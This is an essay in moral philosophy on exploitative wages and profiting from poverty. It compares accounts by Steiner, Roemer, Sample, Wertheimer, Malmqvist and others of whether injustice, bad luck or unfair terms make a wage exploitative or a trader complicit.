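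Faraci's answer to the waiver argument avoids this problem. If I owe you $100 and will pay only $50, you may take the $50 because you can't get any more, and I still owe you the rest. But you had a claim to the $100 before I made my offer, whereas the woman has no claim on the employer until she starts work. Ferguson thinks valid consent gives up a claim to fair terms, and someone who agrees could say that she settled her share in advance. The defender of fair wages then has to say that an employer shouldn't require workers to give up fair pay to get the job.

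Kates accepts that his account doesn't cover shops that raise their prices in an emergency, because customers do not help produce what they buy. It would not cover Locke's captain either, who pays £5,000 for an anchor he did not help make. Kates says such conduct may be wrong for other reasons. But overcharging the captain is one of the clearest cases of profiting from need, and a full account would have to explain what is wrong with it.

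### Double binds

A more recent reply is about the choice the woman faces when she gets the offer. In *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds*, Landström (2025) borrows an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. Hirji imagines a professor without a permanent post who is the only woman and only person of colour in her department. Students from underrepresented groups come to her for support. If she helps them, she loses research time and reinforces a system that puts extra burdens on people like her. If she turns them away, she helps keep the profession as it is. She is in an *oppressive double bind*, because whatever she does helps keep her oppressed.

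Landström thinks many people who consider sweatshop jobs are in the same position. A woman offered such a job confirms that people will work on those terms if she accepts, and remains so poor that the terms would be an improvement if she refuses. Landström concludes that those who benefit from unjust social arrangements have a duty not to put the victims in this bind. On this view, the offer wrongs her even if she turns it down. But an offer of fair pay would not, because she could then escape poverty without accepting exploitation.

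Landström's argument resembles the one about demeaning choices, but it doesn't require settling how much a person needs for a decent life, as Jeremy Snyder's version of that argument does. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that the employer's offer takes away none of the woman's options. Hirji's professor also lets down other people if she refuses, but it is harder to see how a woman who turns down a factory job helps to oppress anyone, including herself. Landström's argument covers only poverty caused by injustice, so it would not apply if a drought had ruined her.

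### If the employer won't pay fairly

Berkey's chief executive may have no intention of paying fair wages but still want to know whether to hire poor workers. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry uses *secondary responsibility* to mean what you ought to do, given that you are not going to do what you really ought to do. For example, a government should not fight an unjust war, but if it is going to fight one, it should avoid killing civilians. It deserves no praise for doing so, but we should still urge it to.

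Barry applies this to people who ought to help someone in need without asking for anything in return. If they won't, it may be morally better for them to exploit that person than to do nothing, unless the exploitation is extremely degrading.

This fits the passer-by at the pit, who has a duty to help for free. Walking away and demanding a large sum are both wrong, so it makes sense to ask which is less bad. This fits the woman's employer less well if, as most people think, the employer was free to hire nobody. An employer who refuses to pay $5 can still avoid doing wrong by never opening the factory, so it's odd to recommend a wrong option instead.

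Horton and Berkey may avoid this difficulty, because they think that staying away can itself be wrong. They can tell the employer to pay $5 and, failing that, to pay $3 rather than hire nobody. Faraci can't say this so easily. Muñoz offers one solution by denying that we should always prefer a permissible option to a wrong one. A critic could then tell the employer that paying $3 is wrong without adding that hiring nobody would be better.

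### Do people blame traders too much?

Most of these replies start from the feeling that an employer who pays $3 is doing something wrong. In *Which is Worse*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Zwolinski wonders whether such feelings are a trick of psychology. He points out that Wertheimer's example describes how bad the marriage is, but not why the woman would be even worse off without it.

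Psychologists have found something similar in how people judge charity. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) begins with Daniel Pallotta, whose for-profit company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years. Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year. When this became public, people criticised him so heavily that the company soon collapsed. Donations from one yearly event fell from $71 million to $11 million.

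Newman and Cain ran four experiments with people from an online pool. In the first three, some participants read about a person who did some good for selfish reasons, and others read about someone equally selfish who did no good:

- A man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. She works at either a homeless shelter or a coffee shop.
- A promoter takes a percentage of the money he raises, for either a charity or a corporation.
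- A business owner who wants more customers spends millions on either charity or advertising.

The table shows how participants rated the person, mainly for morality, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Case | Number of participants | Some good | No good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 102 | 4.75 | 5.62 |
| Promoter | 93 | 5.53 | 6.24 |
| Business owner | 145 in four groups | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Business owner, with a reminder of the alternative | | 6.53 | 5.49 |

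In all three cases, people judged the person who did some good more harshly. The differences were under one point, and the one for the business owner narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the promoter experiment, participants also chose between the expensive promoter and a cheaper one who raised less. To avoid hiring the expensive one, they gave up an average of about $173,000 when raising money for a charity, compared with $59,000 when raising it for a corporation.

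Newman and Cain argue that we compare a selfish donor with an unselfish one, but don't compare a man who buys advertising with one who gives to charity. When they reminded participants that the donor could have bought advertising, and that the advertiser could have given to charity, the ratings reversed. Another 60 people read about both volunteers and rated them about equally moral.

In the fourth experiment, 206 people rated the clothing company Gap, which had promised to give half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People who also read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than people who had read nothing about charity (5.16 against 5.74), but they did not think it less moral (5.93 against 5.86). This is the closest the experiments come to comparing a trader with a bystander. In the other three, both people had selfish aims, and none of the four stories involved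 someone taking unfair advantage of a poor person.

*Benefiting from misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) reports four studies of how people judge those who profit from misfortunes they did not cause, for example by betting that a natural disaster will happen. Participants blamed the profiteers, apparently because they assumed that such people had wicked desires. Perhaps some people blame the employer because they imagine the employer is glad the woman is poor. That would be unfair to an employer who would be equally happy to run the factory in a rich town.

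The blog essay *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015) argues more broadly that many people wrongly think anyone who notices a problem or gets involved with it is then to blame for it, even if they make it slightly better. The title is a joke about quantum mechanics, in which looking at a particle is supposed to change it. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, identifies the author as Jai Dhyani and thinks the essay also describes how people treat entrepreneurs.

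In 2012, the company BBH Labs paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin $20 a day, plus donations, to carry Wi-Fi hotspots at a festival. Critics compared it to dystopian fiction, while people who had done nothing for Austin's homeless that day escaped criticism. When Detroit cut off water to households with unpaid bills, the animal rights group PETA offered to pay the bills of families who went vegan for a month, and people denounced the offer too. *More Drowning Children*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the idea that "touching" a situation creates an obligation, and the writer thinks it explains half the problem.

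If these explanations are right, the feeling that an employer is worse than a firm that stays away is weak evidence that it is worse. The employer's profit is visible and makes us think of what else they could have done with it, but we rarely think of the thousands of firms that could have built in the woman's town and didn't. The feeling also fades when people see both cases together, or reverses when someone reminds them of the alternative.

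But several of Dhyani's examples involve complaints that have little to do with touching a problem. PETA used people's need for water to change what they ate, which many would object to even if every family gained. One reader of the essay points out that firms that profit from cheap homeless labour might lobby against ending homelessness. Such lobbying would harm other people, so the nonworseness claim wouldn't apply to it. The reader admits, though, that the same worry applies to ordinary jobs and that wages in poor countries have kept rising.

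Knowing why we blame traders more than bystanders also doesn't settle which judgement to change. We could blame the employer less, or put more blame on the firm that stayed away. Zwolinski recognises both possibilities, and Berkey's view amounts to the second.

Seeing the two cases together doesn't remove every complaint either. People who read about both volunteers thought the one at the shelter did more good, but they still didn't rate him as the better man. Someone who compares the woman's employer with the firm that stayed away might accept that the employer has done more for her and still think she should be getting $5. The other firm has no share of her $10 an hour to give back, because she never worked there.

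## Does it matter whether the poverty came from injustice or bad luck?

So far it has hardly mattered why the woman had only $2 an hour to fall back on before her employer arrived. Suppose now that she once owned a small weaving workshop, and that while she had it she would have turned down any factory job paying less than $6 an hour. Then she lost it, perhaps because a neighbour with friends in the police seized it, lightning burned it down, or she gambled it away. In each case, the employer now offers her $3 an hour.

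The employer had nothing to do with the loss in any of these cases. Some philosophers nevertheless think the employer exploits her only if an injustice caused her poverty. Others think a $3 wage is just as unfair after a fire as after a theft.

### A stolen wallet

Hillel Steiner argues that every exploitative deal has an injustice somewhere in its past. As a libertarian, he thinks justice means respecting people's rights over themselves and their property, so a deal that both sides freely accept can't be unjust unless someone has violated such a right.

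Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, illustrates Steiner's account of exploitation with a car auction. The seller would accept $500. One bidder would pay up to $800 and a rival up to $1,000, but a thief has stolen the rival's wallet, so the first bidder gets the car for $600. Without the theft, it would have sold for at least $810, so the seller has lost at least $210 and the buyer has gained. On Steiner's account, the buyer exploits the seller, despite having stolen nothing.

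The same reasoning applies to wages. If the neighbour seized the woman's workshop, she now accepts $3 an hour where she would otherwise have held out for $6. The employer makes $7 an hour from her instead of $4 or less, and so exploits her. Even an employer who paid $5, the wage we have been calling fair, would exploit her a little. The result is the same if gangsters burned down a rival factory that would have paid her $6, although they violated the rival's rights and not hers. But if lightning destroyed her workshop, the employer doesn't exploit her by paying $3, however much more they could afford to pay.

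This gives Steiner an answer to Zwolinski, who reasons that a firm violates nobody's rights by doing nothing for poor people, so it can't violate their rights by doing something for them. Ferguson replies that a person who has lost property to a thief has a right to the better terms she could have got if she still had it. For example, a woman who would never have sold a family heirloom for less than $10,000 loses her house to an arsonist and, in desperation, sells the heirloom for $100. The sale leaves her better off, but Ferguson thinks she had a right to much more.

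Ferguson contrasts buying an heirloom for $100 from someone whose house an arsonist burned down with helping someone whose house lightning destroyed, which seems innocent. But the two cases differ in both the cause of the fire and the harshness of the bargain. If we keep the price at $100 and change only the cause, buying the heirloom after a lightning strike seems about as bad as buying it after an arson. This suggests that the purchase seems wrong mostly because of the low price.

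Ferguson also found a gap in Steiner's account. Suppose a woman lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and wouldn't take a job for less than $40,000, which nobody will pay her. A thief takes the investment, and she has to accept $20,000 from an employer who usually pays $30,000. Steiner compares this deal with the one the two sides would have made if nobody had violated any rights, but without the theft they would have made no deal. Ferguson instead compares her options before and after the theft. She had a better option before the theft than any she has now, and the employer does better because she lost it.

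### Who owes her the difference?

In Steiner's account, one person violates rights and another gains. None of his conditions concerns what the trader knew, so a trader can exploit someone without knowing it. In the auction, the buyer may not notice that the rival has left, and the thief may never have heard of the auction. If exploitation is wrong, it is hard to say who committed the wrong.

Ferguson compares the buyer to someone who buys stolen goods in good faith. That person does nothing wrong by buying the goods, but may have to return them after learning about the theft. If they refuse, they are responsible for refusing but still not for the theft. The thief is therefore the best candidate for the blame, and Ferguson considers whether thieves, like drunk drivers, are negligent about what their crimes may lead to. In the theory he ends up defending, a trader exploits someone only if the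 trader correctly believes that an injustice has weakened that person's position and that the trader is gaining from it.

The neighbour therefore owes the woman the workshop and the income she lost with it. An employer who doesn't know about the seizure is not to blame for offering her $3, at least by Steiner's standards. But if she tells the employer what happened, the employer becomes responsible for the wage from then on.

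The employer's and the neighbour's debts to her overlap. She loses $3 an hour in wages, or $6,000 over a 2,000-hour year. If the employer raises her pay to $6 an hour, it is covering a loss that the neighbour caused, and could reasonably ask the neighbour to reimburse it. If the neighbour pays her the $6,000 instead, she has recovered her loss, but it is unclear whether the employer may keep the extra profit.

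### Where injustice stops and bad luck starts

Steiner's contrast between theft and lightning depends on a theory of what people have rights to, and libertarians disagree about that. Suppose nobody seized the woman's workshop, but her grandparents grazed goats on open land until the employer's family fenced it off. Robert Nozick thought people may take unowned land if they leave others no worse off or compensate those they do. If the fence did her grandparents no harm, or the family compensated them, the woman's poverty is bad luck on his view.

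Steiner thinks that natural resources belong to everyone equally. Anyone who takes some must pay the others its market value, and their ownership ends when they die. On this view, the employer's family may have been violating her rights for decades. Steiner even counts genes as a natural resource, so people born with valuable talents owe money to a fund for people born with less valuable ones. Ferguson points out that a trader could therefore exploit someone by profiting from a disability she was born with, which most of us would call bad luck.

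A fire can lead to an injustice in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of theories like Steiner's, which holds that justice requires people to help victims of natural disasters. If nobody helped the woman after the lightning, somebody failed to give her the help that justice required, and that is part of the reason she accepts $3. This defence makes Steiner's view more plausible, but mainly by removing the difference between theft and fire that made the view distinctive.

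### Roemer's test

The economist John Roemer asks whether the division of property in a society is fair now, regardless of how individuals came by what they have. On his account, the rest of society exploits a group if the group would be better off, and everyone else worse off, if it left with a certain share of the society's assets.

Suppose a town has 10 owners and 90 workers. The owners hold all the land and machinery, worth $1 million, and the workers earn $3 an hour. If the workers left with only what they now own, they would earn $2, so they are better off staying. But if they left with an equal share of the town's assets, $10,000 each or $900,000 in total, they might earn $7 an hour, while the owners would have little property and nobody to work for them. On this version of the test, the owners exploit the workers.

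Roemer uses different shares to define different kinds of exploitation. Feudal serfs would have been better off leaving with their own land and labour, because the protection their lord gave in return for their dues had no real value. Capitalist exploitation is the kind in the example, where the workers would be better off with an equal share of transferable assets, such as land and machines. For socialist exploitation, the equal share also includes talents and skills.

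This test can give the same result whether the poverty came from theft or lightning. Ten families might own everything in the town because they seized the other 90 families' workshops, or because lightning burned down every workshop but theirs. Either way, the other 90 families would be better off with an equal share. So Roemer can condemn the $3 wage after a fire, but only if we already agree that people should have an equal share.

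The test also has trouble with cases in which the groups hardly deal with each other. In an example from Jon Elster, a group of puritans works hard only because it enjoys looking down on a lazy group nearby. The lazy group, put off by the puritans, works less than is good for it. The two groups start with equal assets and never trade. The lazy group would be better off without the puritans, and the puritans would be worse off without anyone to despise, so under the test the puritans seem to exploit the lazy group. Roemer avoided this result by adding that exploiters must dominate the people they exploit, but he admitted that he had no clear account of domination.

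A bigger difficulty for our purposes is that Roemer's test applies to groups, so it does not show what any one owner has done wrong or could do about it. If one employer in the town paid $5, the workers as a group would still do better with an equal share, and the test would give the same result for the owners.

### Sample and the honest builder

Ruth Sample's objection to profiting from injustice is more about how an employer treats a worker. She argues that we fail to respect a person when we take advantage of an injustice she has suffered. *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes, 2017) quotes her example of a running-shoe factory that pays $2 a day in a village where people usually earn $1. The staff work 80 hours a week, and the shoes sell for $95 a pair, half of which is profit. Sample thinks the factory exploits its workers even if $2 is the going rate.

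Sample's principle seems too broad, even though many people would agree with its verdict on the factory. Zwolinski imagines a builder who rebuilds a house after an arson attack and charges the normal price. The builder profits from the crime, but it would be odd to say that they exploit the owner. Barnes adds that the principle would condemn every business in the developing world, including those that pay well. Many respectable people also make a living from other people's troubles. Wertheimer (2014) lists doctors, lawyers, plumbers and directors of homeless shelters in *Exploitation in Clinical Research*.

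Sample could say that the builder doesn't take advantage of the arson, because the builder charges this customer what anyone else would be charged. But then the complaint about the shoe factory would have to be that its terms are worse than they should be, and we could make that complaint without mentioning injustice.

### When only the terms matter

Wertheimer, Zwolinski and Mikhail Valdman think this is the complaint we should be making. In a case Barnes adapts from Valdman and Zwolinski, a passenger falls off a cruise ship, and someone on deck will throw her a life preserver only if she signs away 75 percent of everything she ever earns. For Valdman, it doesn't matter whether she is in the water because of bad luck, carelessness or injustice, though it would matter if the person on deck had pushed her. Zwolinski similarly argues that it would be wrong to demand everything a traveller owns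 in return for rescuing her from a desert, even if she got stranded by planning the trip badly.

These are the verdicts on the woman's wage if we apply each account to her workshop:

| Account | A neighbour seized it | Lightning burned it | She gambled it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner | Exploitation below $6 | Not exploitation | Not exploitation |
| Sample, on injustice | Disrespectful if the employer takes advantage of the seizure | No injustice to take advantage of | No injustice to take advantage of |
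| Roemer | Exploitation if workers would do better with a fair share | The same test | The same test |
| Only the terms matter | Exploitation below $5 | Exploitation below $5 | Exploitation below $5 |

Steiner's verdict on the fire is the hardest to accept. Sample can say that a $3 wage is disrespectful because it leaves the woman's basic needs unmet, but Steiner can appeal only to rights. He could say that the employer is mean to her but not unjust, much as Locke distinguished the law of trade from the law of charity. But it is hard to believe that only the woman who lost her workshop to a thief is underpaid, when the woman who lost hers to lightning does the same work for the same $3.

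The gambler is a harder case for people who care only about the terms. If traders must go easy on anyone in need, people can take risks at the traders' expense. This worry has some force when the stakes are high, but a gambler who lost her workshop would still fall from at least $6 an hour to $5, so the protection would do little to encourage gambling.

Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation: A primer*, adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper lazes about, and by January the grasshopper has nothing to eat. Without a deal, the ant's welfare will be 3, which is just enough, and the grasshopper's will be 2, which is misery. The ant then sells the grasshopper food at a very high price, which raises the grasshopper to 3 and the ant to 12. Even then, the ant has less than he deserves for his work.

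Steiner would see nothing unjust here, because nobody has violated the grasshopper's rights. Vrousalis disagrees and asks us to imagine that the grasshopper's idleness has landed her at the bottom of a pit, where the ant offers her work at $1 a day for the rest of her life. Vrousalis thinks that if a passer-by exploits a blameless person in a pit by making such an offer, the ant exploits the grasshopper too.

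Serena Olsaretti's work suggests a position in between. Even if someone is responsible for a bad choice, that doesn't settle how much she should lose because of it. The employer could perhaps pay the gambler somewhat less than $5, but that wouldn't justify paying her the least she will accept.

### The lawyer and the college

In his lecture slides, Wertheimer distinguishes taking unfair advantage of a person from taking advantage of an unfairness to that person. In his example, a firm unjustly fires a lawyer earning $150,000 a year, and a community college then offers him $30,000 to teach. The college only takes advantage of an unfairness, since it benefits from the lawyer's bad treatment without treating him badly itself.

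Suppose a law firm violates a lawyer's rights by firing him from a $150,000 job, and he takes a job teaching at a college for $30,000. Steiner seems to have to say that the college exploits him, since he would never have taken that salary otherwise and the college has probably got a better teacher than it could normally afford. But this is difficult to believe if the college pays all its teachers $30,000. The law firm caused his loss of $120,000 a year and should pay for it. If the college had to make up the difference, it would be paying him five times what his colleagues get, and it would hire somebody else.

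Suppose instead that the college normally pays $45,000 and offers the lawyer $30,000 because it has heard that he is desperate. Now it does seem to exploit him, as it would if he were desperate because of a house fire. Similarly, the employer of Ferguson's woman with the stolen investment usually pays $30,000 but offers her only $20,000. Her case looks like exploitation, but the lower offer may explain that better than the theft does. Ferguson recognises this reply, though he doesn't think an employer has to change the usual wage to exploit someone.

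The lawyer's case is easy because we can compare his pay with that of colleagues whom nobody has wronged. We may not be able to make that comparison in the woman's town. If a few powerful families seized all the workshops, everyone there will be desperate, and $3 will be the going rate. An employer who pays it treats her no worse than anyone else, but the rate is low because of the seizures.

People who look only at the terms therefore have to decide which terms are fair, and history can matter to that decision. Suppose a fair deal splits the gain equally. The woman's work is worth $10, so if she has $2 to fall back on, the fair wage is $6. If she still had the workshop and could refuse anything under $6, the fair wage would be $8. Calling $6 fair therefore takes the loss of her workshop for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a tourist who has to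 sell her phone cheaply because a burglar has emptied her hotel room.

Barnes argues that Sample confuses the price in Wertheimer's imaginary competitive market with the price in the actual market, and that many sweatshop wages are probably lower than the imaginary market's. He thinks an unjust background is evidence that a wage may be exploitative, but is not enough to make it so. This seems right, although Barnes admits that he can't say what the imaginary wage would be. It is hard to know how much of a town's poverty to leave out when imagining that market.

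### Treating an injustice as a misfortune

*'Relief of oppression'*, a paper on medical research in the developing world, quotes Wertheimer's view that "Justice relates to background situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions". Barnes also quotes his remark that we can't reasonably ask the richer side to make up for such an injustice by changing the terms of one deal. So a trader with no special responsibility for an injustice may treat it much like a misfortune. But Wertheimer added that it may still be quite wrong to trade with the victim on unfair terms. At most, he would let the employer pay the woman only the $5 that they should pay anyone. He would not let them pay her $3 because somebody else robbed her.

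There is a good practical reason to agree with him. Suppose, as Steiner's account implies, that employers had to pay $6 to robbery victims but could pay $3 to people whose workshops had burned down. An employer with a choice would hire the fire victims, and the people the rule was meant to protect would be left with $2.

But the advice to treat an injustice as a misfortune can be wrong, because stolen property, unlike property destroyed by lightning, can be returned. If the employer bought the woman's looms from the neighbour who stole them and now pays her to work at them, the employer has her property, and a fair wage doesn't settle that. Even an employer who bought the looms in good faith can't regard her loss as bad luck after learning where they came from. An employer who helped to bring about the injustice isn't entitled to Wertheimer's excuse either. Erik Malmqvist goes further and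 argues that profiting from an injustice can make a trader complicit in it.

Barnes accepts Wertheimer's view of what makes a deal exploitative but thinks we need to know more to judge whether the deal is permissible. If we ask only whether both sides agreed and gained, he says, we treat the existing distribution of wealth as if it were just. That is a fair criticism of people who use the nonworseness claim to defend sweatshops, but it doesn't show that the employer in particular must correct the distribution.

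Treating injustice and misfortune alike also does not have to mean asking less of the employer. Philosophers use certain examples to argue that people who benefit from injustice have special duties to its victims. *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013) argues that these examples equally support the view that people who are well off through good luck have special duties to people who are badly off through bad luck. If so, the employer may owe as much to the victim of the lightning as to the victim of the theft.

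In *Defeating Wrongdoing*, whose abstract appears on the website Private Law Theory, Göran Duus-Otterström and Edward Page argue that we have a reason to help victims of wrongdoing before victims of bad luck. Their reason is that correcting a wrong is valuable in itself, whoever does it, and not that it benefits the wrongdoers. But they accept that other things can matter more, such as how much harm we could relieve, and that the reason may apply differently to people depending on their connection to the wrong. So if two equally poor women apply for one $5 job, and a thief ruined one and lightning ruined the other, the employer may have some reason to hire the woman who was robbed. The wage should be $5 whichever woman is hired.

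## Does profiting from an injustice make the trader an accomplice in it?

Suppose a few powerful families have seized all the workshops in the woman's town, and an employer hires her for the fair wage of $5 an hour. She has little reason to complain about her pay. But the families still hold the workshops, thousands of her neighbours still live on $2 an hour, and the employer makes more money as a result. Those neighbours might have a complaint against the employer too, even though the employer has never met them.

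In a 2013 article, Erik Malmqvist argues that people who take advantage of an injustice become complicit in keeping it going. Being complicit in a wrong means being accountable for it because of one's connection to it, even though other people mainly carry it out.

Malmqvist considers three kinds of trade: a drug company runs a clinical trial in a poor country among people who have little other access to medical care, a clothing firm uses a sweatshop, and a well-off household hires someone who badly needs the money to do its domestic work. In each case, the weaker party agrees to the deal and gains from it, but many others suffer from the same injustice and gain nothing.

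Malmqvist separates two wrongs with different victims. Offering unfair terms wrongs the person who accepts them, while complicity wrongs everyone the injustice disadvantages. A drug company could treat its trial participants generously and still wrong people in the next district who have no clinic.

If he is right, the employer may also lose the defence that hiring the woman is no worse than staying away. This defence, the nonworseness claim, applies only to trades that harm nobody else. It fails if hiring her helps to keep her neighbours poor, however pleased she is with the job.

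### What makes someone an accomplice?

A trader might be complicit because they share the wrongdoers' intention, have a bad character, or contribute causally to the injustice. Malmqvist accepts only causal contribution as a ground for complicity.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed the first idea in a 2000 book on complicity. He wanted to explain how people can be accountable for harm they do together when no individual makes a difference. In his best-known example, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, so many planes took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally took part in the raid. He thinks people can act together even if some don't care whether the group succeeds, as long as they have overlapping ideas of the end they are contributing to.

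The idea that an accomplice joins a wrongdoer's plan would cover an employer who agreed with the families to keep the workshops out of their owners' hands. But most employers have no such agreement. They want to make shirts at a profit and would carry on if the families sold the workshops and moved away. The idea fits even less well where the injustice is *structural*, meaning that social rules and many people's conduct produce it together, because there may be no wrongdoer whose plan the trader could join.

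Critics also say that Kutz's account is too broad because it makes partners in a crime hard to tell apart from people who merely contribute to it. Malmqvist and the philosopher András Szigeti mention this criticism in a later article, *Exploitation and Joint Action*.

The second idea is that profiting from injustice reveals something bad about the trader, such as indifference to the victims. It often does, but this doesn't connect the trader to the wrong. If two employers run identical factories, and one is sorry about the seizures while the other is delighted, the delighted one is a worse person, but both factories do equally much to keep the families in power. Someone who hires no one but enjoys reading about the seizures has a bad character without being an accomplice.

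The remaining view is that complicity requires causal contribution. The employer is then complicit only if the trade helps the injustice continue, much as someone can enable a harm that others started. This view sensibly implies that a builder who repairs a house after an arson attack is not complicit if he does nothing to make further fires likely.

### How a trade can keep an injustice going

Malmqvist describes two causal routes. The first is that the trade gives people reasons to keep the injustice in place.

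Suppose the employer has 200 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. If the families gave the workshops back, none of them would accept less than $6 an hour. An employer who now pays $5 would make at least $1 an hour less per worker, or $400,000 a year in total. One who now pays $3 would lose at least $1.2 million. Both are better off if the families keep what they took, but the one who pays unfairly has more to lose. So although unfair pay and complicity are separate wrongs, unfair pay tends to make the complicity worse.

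The second route to complicity is signaling that this kind of profit is acceptable. When a respected firm runs a factory in the town, other firms may conclude that they can do the same without embarrassment, and the families may conclude that nobody minds what they did. A household that employs a poorly paid cleaner may make the arrangement seem normal to its friends.

Neither route requires the trader to want the injustice to last. But both depend on how people respond, and critics have good reason to ask for evidence.

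### One trader among many

An employer could reply that the families would keep the workshops even if this factory did not exist. If 50 other firms also profit from the town's poverty, adding or removing one changes nothing.

Barry rejected the same excuse from the ten people who poisoned Sally's river, and it may be no better coming from a firm. But each polluter's waste was in the water that killed her, while it is harder to show that a particular factory contributed to the families' decision to keep the workshops.

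One objection is that a trade's effects on an injustice are too uncertain to trace. Malmqvist replies that people answer for risking harm as well as for causing it. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done something wrong. A trader who knowingly makes an injustice more likely to last could be at fault in the same way, even if nobody can show that the trade made it last longer.

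Even a very small risk can matter when an injustice affects many people. Suppose that giving back the workshops would be worth $4,000 a year to each of 10,000 people, or $40 million in total. If the factory adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying this by a year, the expected cost to them is $4,000, which is what the woman would lose in a year if the employer paid her $3 an hour instead of $5.

However, nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion, and at 1 in 10 billion the expected cost is less than a cent. The factory might also make the return of the workshops more likely. Workers with wages can save, pay for a lawyer or organise, and a firm that needs literate workers may want better schools. Drunk driving has no comparable benefit. So the reply about risk succeeds only if we have reason to think a trade does more to preserve the injustice than to weaken it, and this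 will vary from trade to trade.

### Having a motive and acting on it

A further objection is that people can have a reason to oppose reform without opposing it. Undertakers profit from deaths, but we don't suspect them of obstructing road safety laws. An employer who would lose $400,000 if the families returned the workshops might still vote to force them to.

There is evidence that large companies often use or commit injustice to strengthen their bargaining position in later deals, which *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (Wenner and Gray, 2026) calls *stage setting*. When China was drafting a new labour contract law, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai and the US-China Business Council warned that the proposed protections would be "prohibitively expensive" and would damage foreign investment. The final law protected workers less than the draft had.

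Wenner and Gray also give an example from medical research. Many poorer countries used to limit patents on medicines, and some allowed none. Drug companies were among the main supporters of a World Trade Organization agreement that made all its members recognise strong patents. This weakened the makers of cheap copies, and the prices of many essential medicines rose. Since access to health care is one of the main reasons people in poorer countries join trials, Wenner and Gray argue that the industry's lobbying helps it recruit them for fewer benefits. This seems plausible, though they don't estimate how much less the participants get.

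These companies did more than trade, so the examples don't show that trading alone makes anyone complicit. But a firm can affect policy without lobbying. Wenner and Gray point out that governments compete for investment and know that firms may leave if wages or taxes go up. Some governments set up export zones where they don't intend to enforce the normal labour rules. A factory whose owner never speaks to a minister can still give the minister a reason to leave the law as it is. This is the first of Malmqvist's routes, and it doesn't depend on the owner opposing anything. The minister is still mainly responsible for the decision.

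The argument is weaker for small traders. Wenner and Gray accept that a tow-truck driver probably has nothing to do with why a customer is stranded. The same goes for a shopkeeper with one assistant, since no government would worry if the shopkeeper left.

Joseph Millum doubts that a trader's duty to fight injustice has much to do with the trade. In *The ethics of transactions in an unjust world*, he starts from the fact that no individual can correct the world's injustice, so people have to deal with each other in spite of it. According to Wenner and Gray, he argues that those who benefit from unjust institutions may well have a duty to reform them, but would have it even if they never traded with the victims. The duty therefore shouldn't affect how we judge a particular deal.

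Wenner and Gray reply that for large firms the deals and the injustice reinforce each other, because low wages leave more money for lobbying that keeps wages low. Millum's separation of the two makes sense for the shopkeeper, but it would be strange to judge a multinational's wages without asking whether it had campaigned against a minimum wage.

### A concerned neighbour

Malmqvist's two wrongs can occur separately. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025), in the Swedish article *Exploatering och social underordning* ("Exploitation and social subordination"), describe a desert café that sells water at the market price to a hiker who is dying of thirst and would pay far more. They don't think the owner exploits the hiker, because the gain isn't excessive. There is also no injustice for the owner to be complicit in, because nobody made the desert dry.

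Suppose a migrant woman's visa lets her do only domestic work. A neighbour feels sorry for her and hires her as a cleaner, at a generous wage and with short hours. The neighbour is not exploiting her. But the neighbour has a clean house and more free time because of an unjust rule, and would lose both if the rule changed and the cleaner could go back to nursing. The neighbour has also shown other families on the street that the system works nicely. If Malmqvist's two routes are real, the neighbour has contributed a little to keeping the system in place, even though she has treated her cleaner well.

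Calling the neighbour an accomplice sounds harsh, but the philosopher Robin Zheng offers a way to soften the criticism. *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* distinguishes *summative* criticism, which passes a final judgement on how someone has acted, from *formative* criticism, which aims only to help them do better. Zheng thinks the penalties that go with a summative judgement are justified only under certain conditions. We could tell the neighbour that her arrangement helps to support an unjust rule, and suggest what she might do about it, without treating her as a culprit.

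What a trader ought to do depends on whom she has wronged. An exploiter owes the worker better terms. The neighbour already offers good terms, and raising her cleaner's pay again would do nothing for the other migrants whom the visa rule holds back. If she owes them anything, it is to help change the rule, for instance by supporting a campaign against it. An employer who pays $3 in a town where workshops were seized would owe the workers a fair wage and everyone who lost a workshop some effort on their behalf, and sacking the workers would fulfil neither duty.

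### Profiting at one remove

Many people profit from the poor without ever dealing with them. In *Exploitation and Joint Action*, Malmqvist and Szigeti begin with an elderly man who hires a poor migrant woman to do his housework for very little money. They then imagine three versions of his adult son:

- The *fortunate son* lives elsewhere and receives an unexpected gift of money. He doesn't know that his father saved it by underpaying the woman.
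- The *exacting son* also lives elsewhere. He keeps asking for money and, when his father says that the household costs too much to run, tells him to cut his costs and doesn't care how. The father hires the woman and sends him the savings, and the son knows where they came from.
- The *son at home* suggests hiring the woman, interprets for his father and enjoys the meals she cooks. His father alone sets her pay.

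None of the sons made the deal, so none of them counts as an exploiter under theories of exploitation, which focus on the person who sets the terms. Malmqvist and Szigeti think this is wrong about the son at home. They use Michael Bratman's theory of what it takes for two people to act together. Each must intend the joint activity, including the other's part in it, and adjust what he does to what the other is doing. All of this must be common knowledge between them. The son at home and his father meet these conditions. For example, if the woman wanted to leave for a better job, the son would try to talk her out of it. He therefore exploits her together with his father.

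The exacting son doesn't meet them, because he would have been just as happy if his father had spent less on food. He is still complicit and blameworthy because he knowingly encouraged his father. Malmqvist and Szigeti compare him to a gun shop employee who sells a weapon to someone he knows is planning a murder, and so contributes to the killing without sharing the killer's aim.

| | Connection to the exploitation | What he owes |
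|---|---|---|
| Fortunate son | Benefits innocently | Arguably some redress, once he learns where the money came from |
| Exacting son | Knowingly contributes | Giving up the money, and probably passing it on to the woman |
| Son at home | Exploits her jointly with his father | Similar redress, made together with his father, and an apology for what they did |

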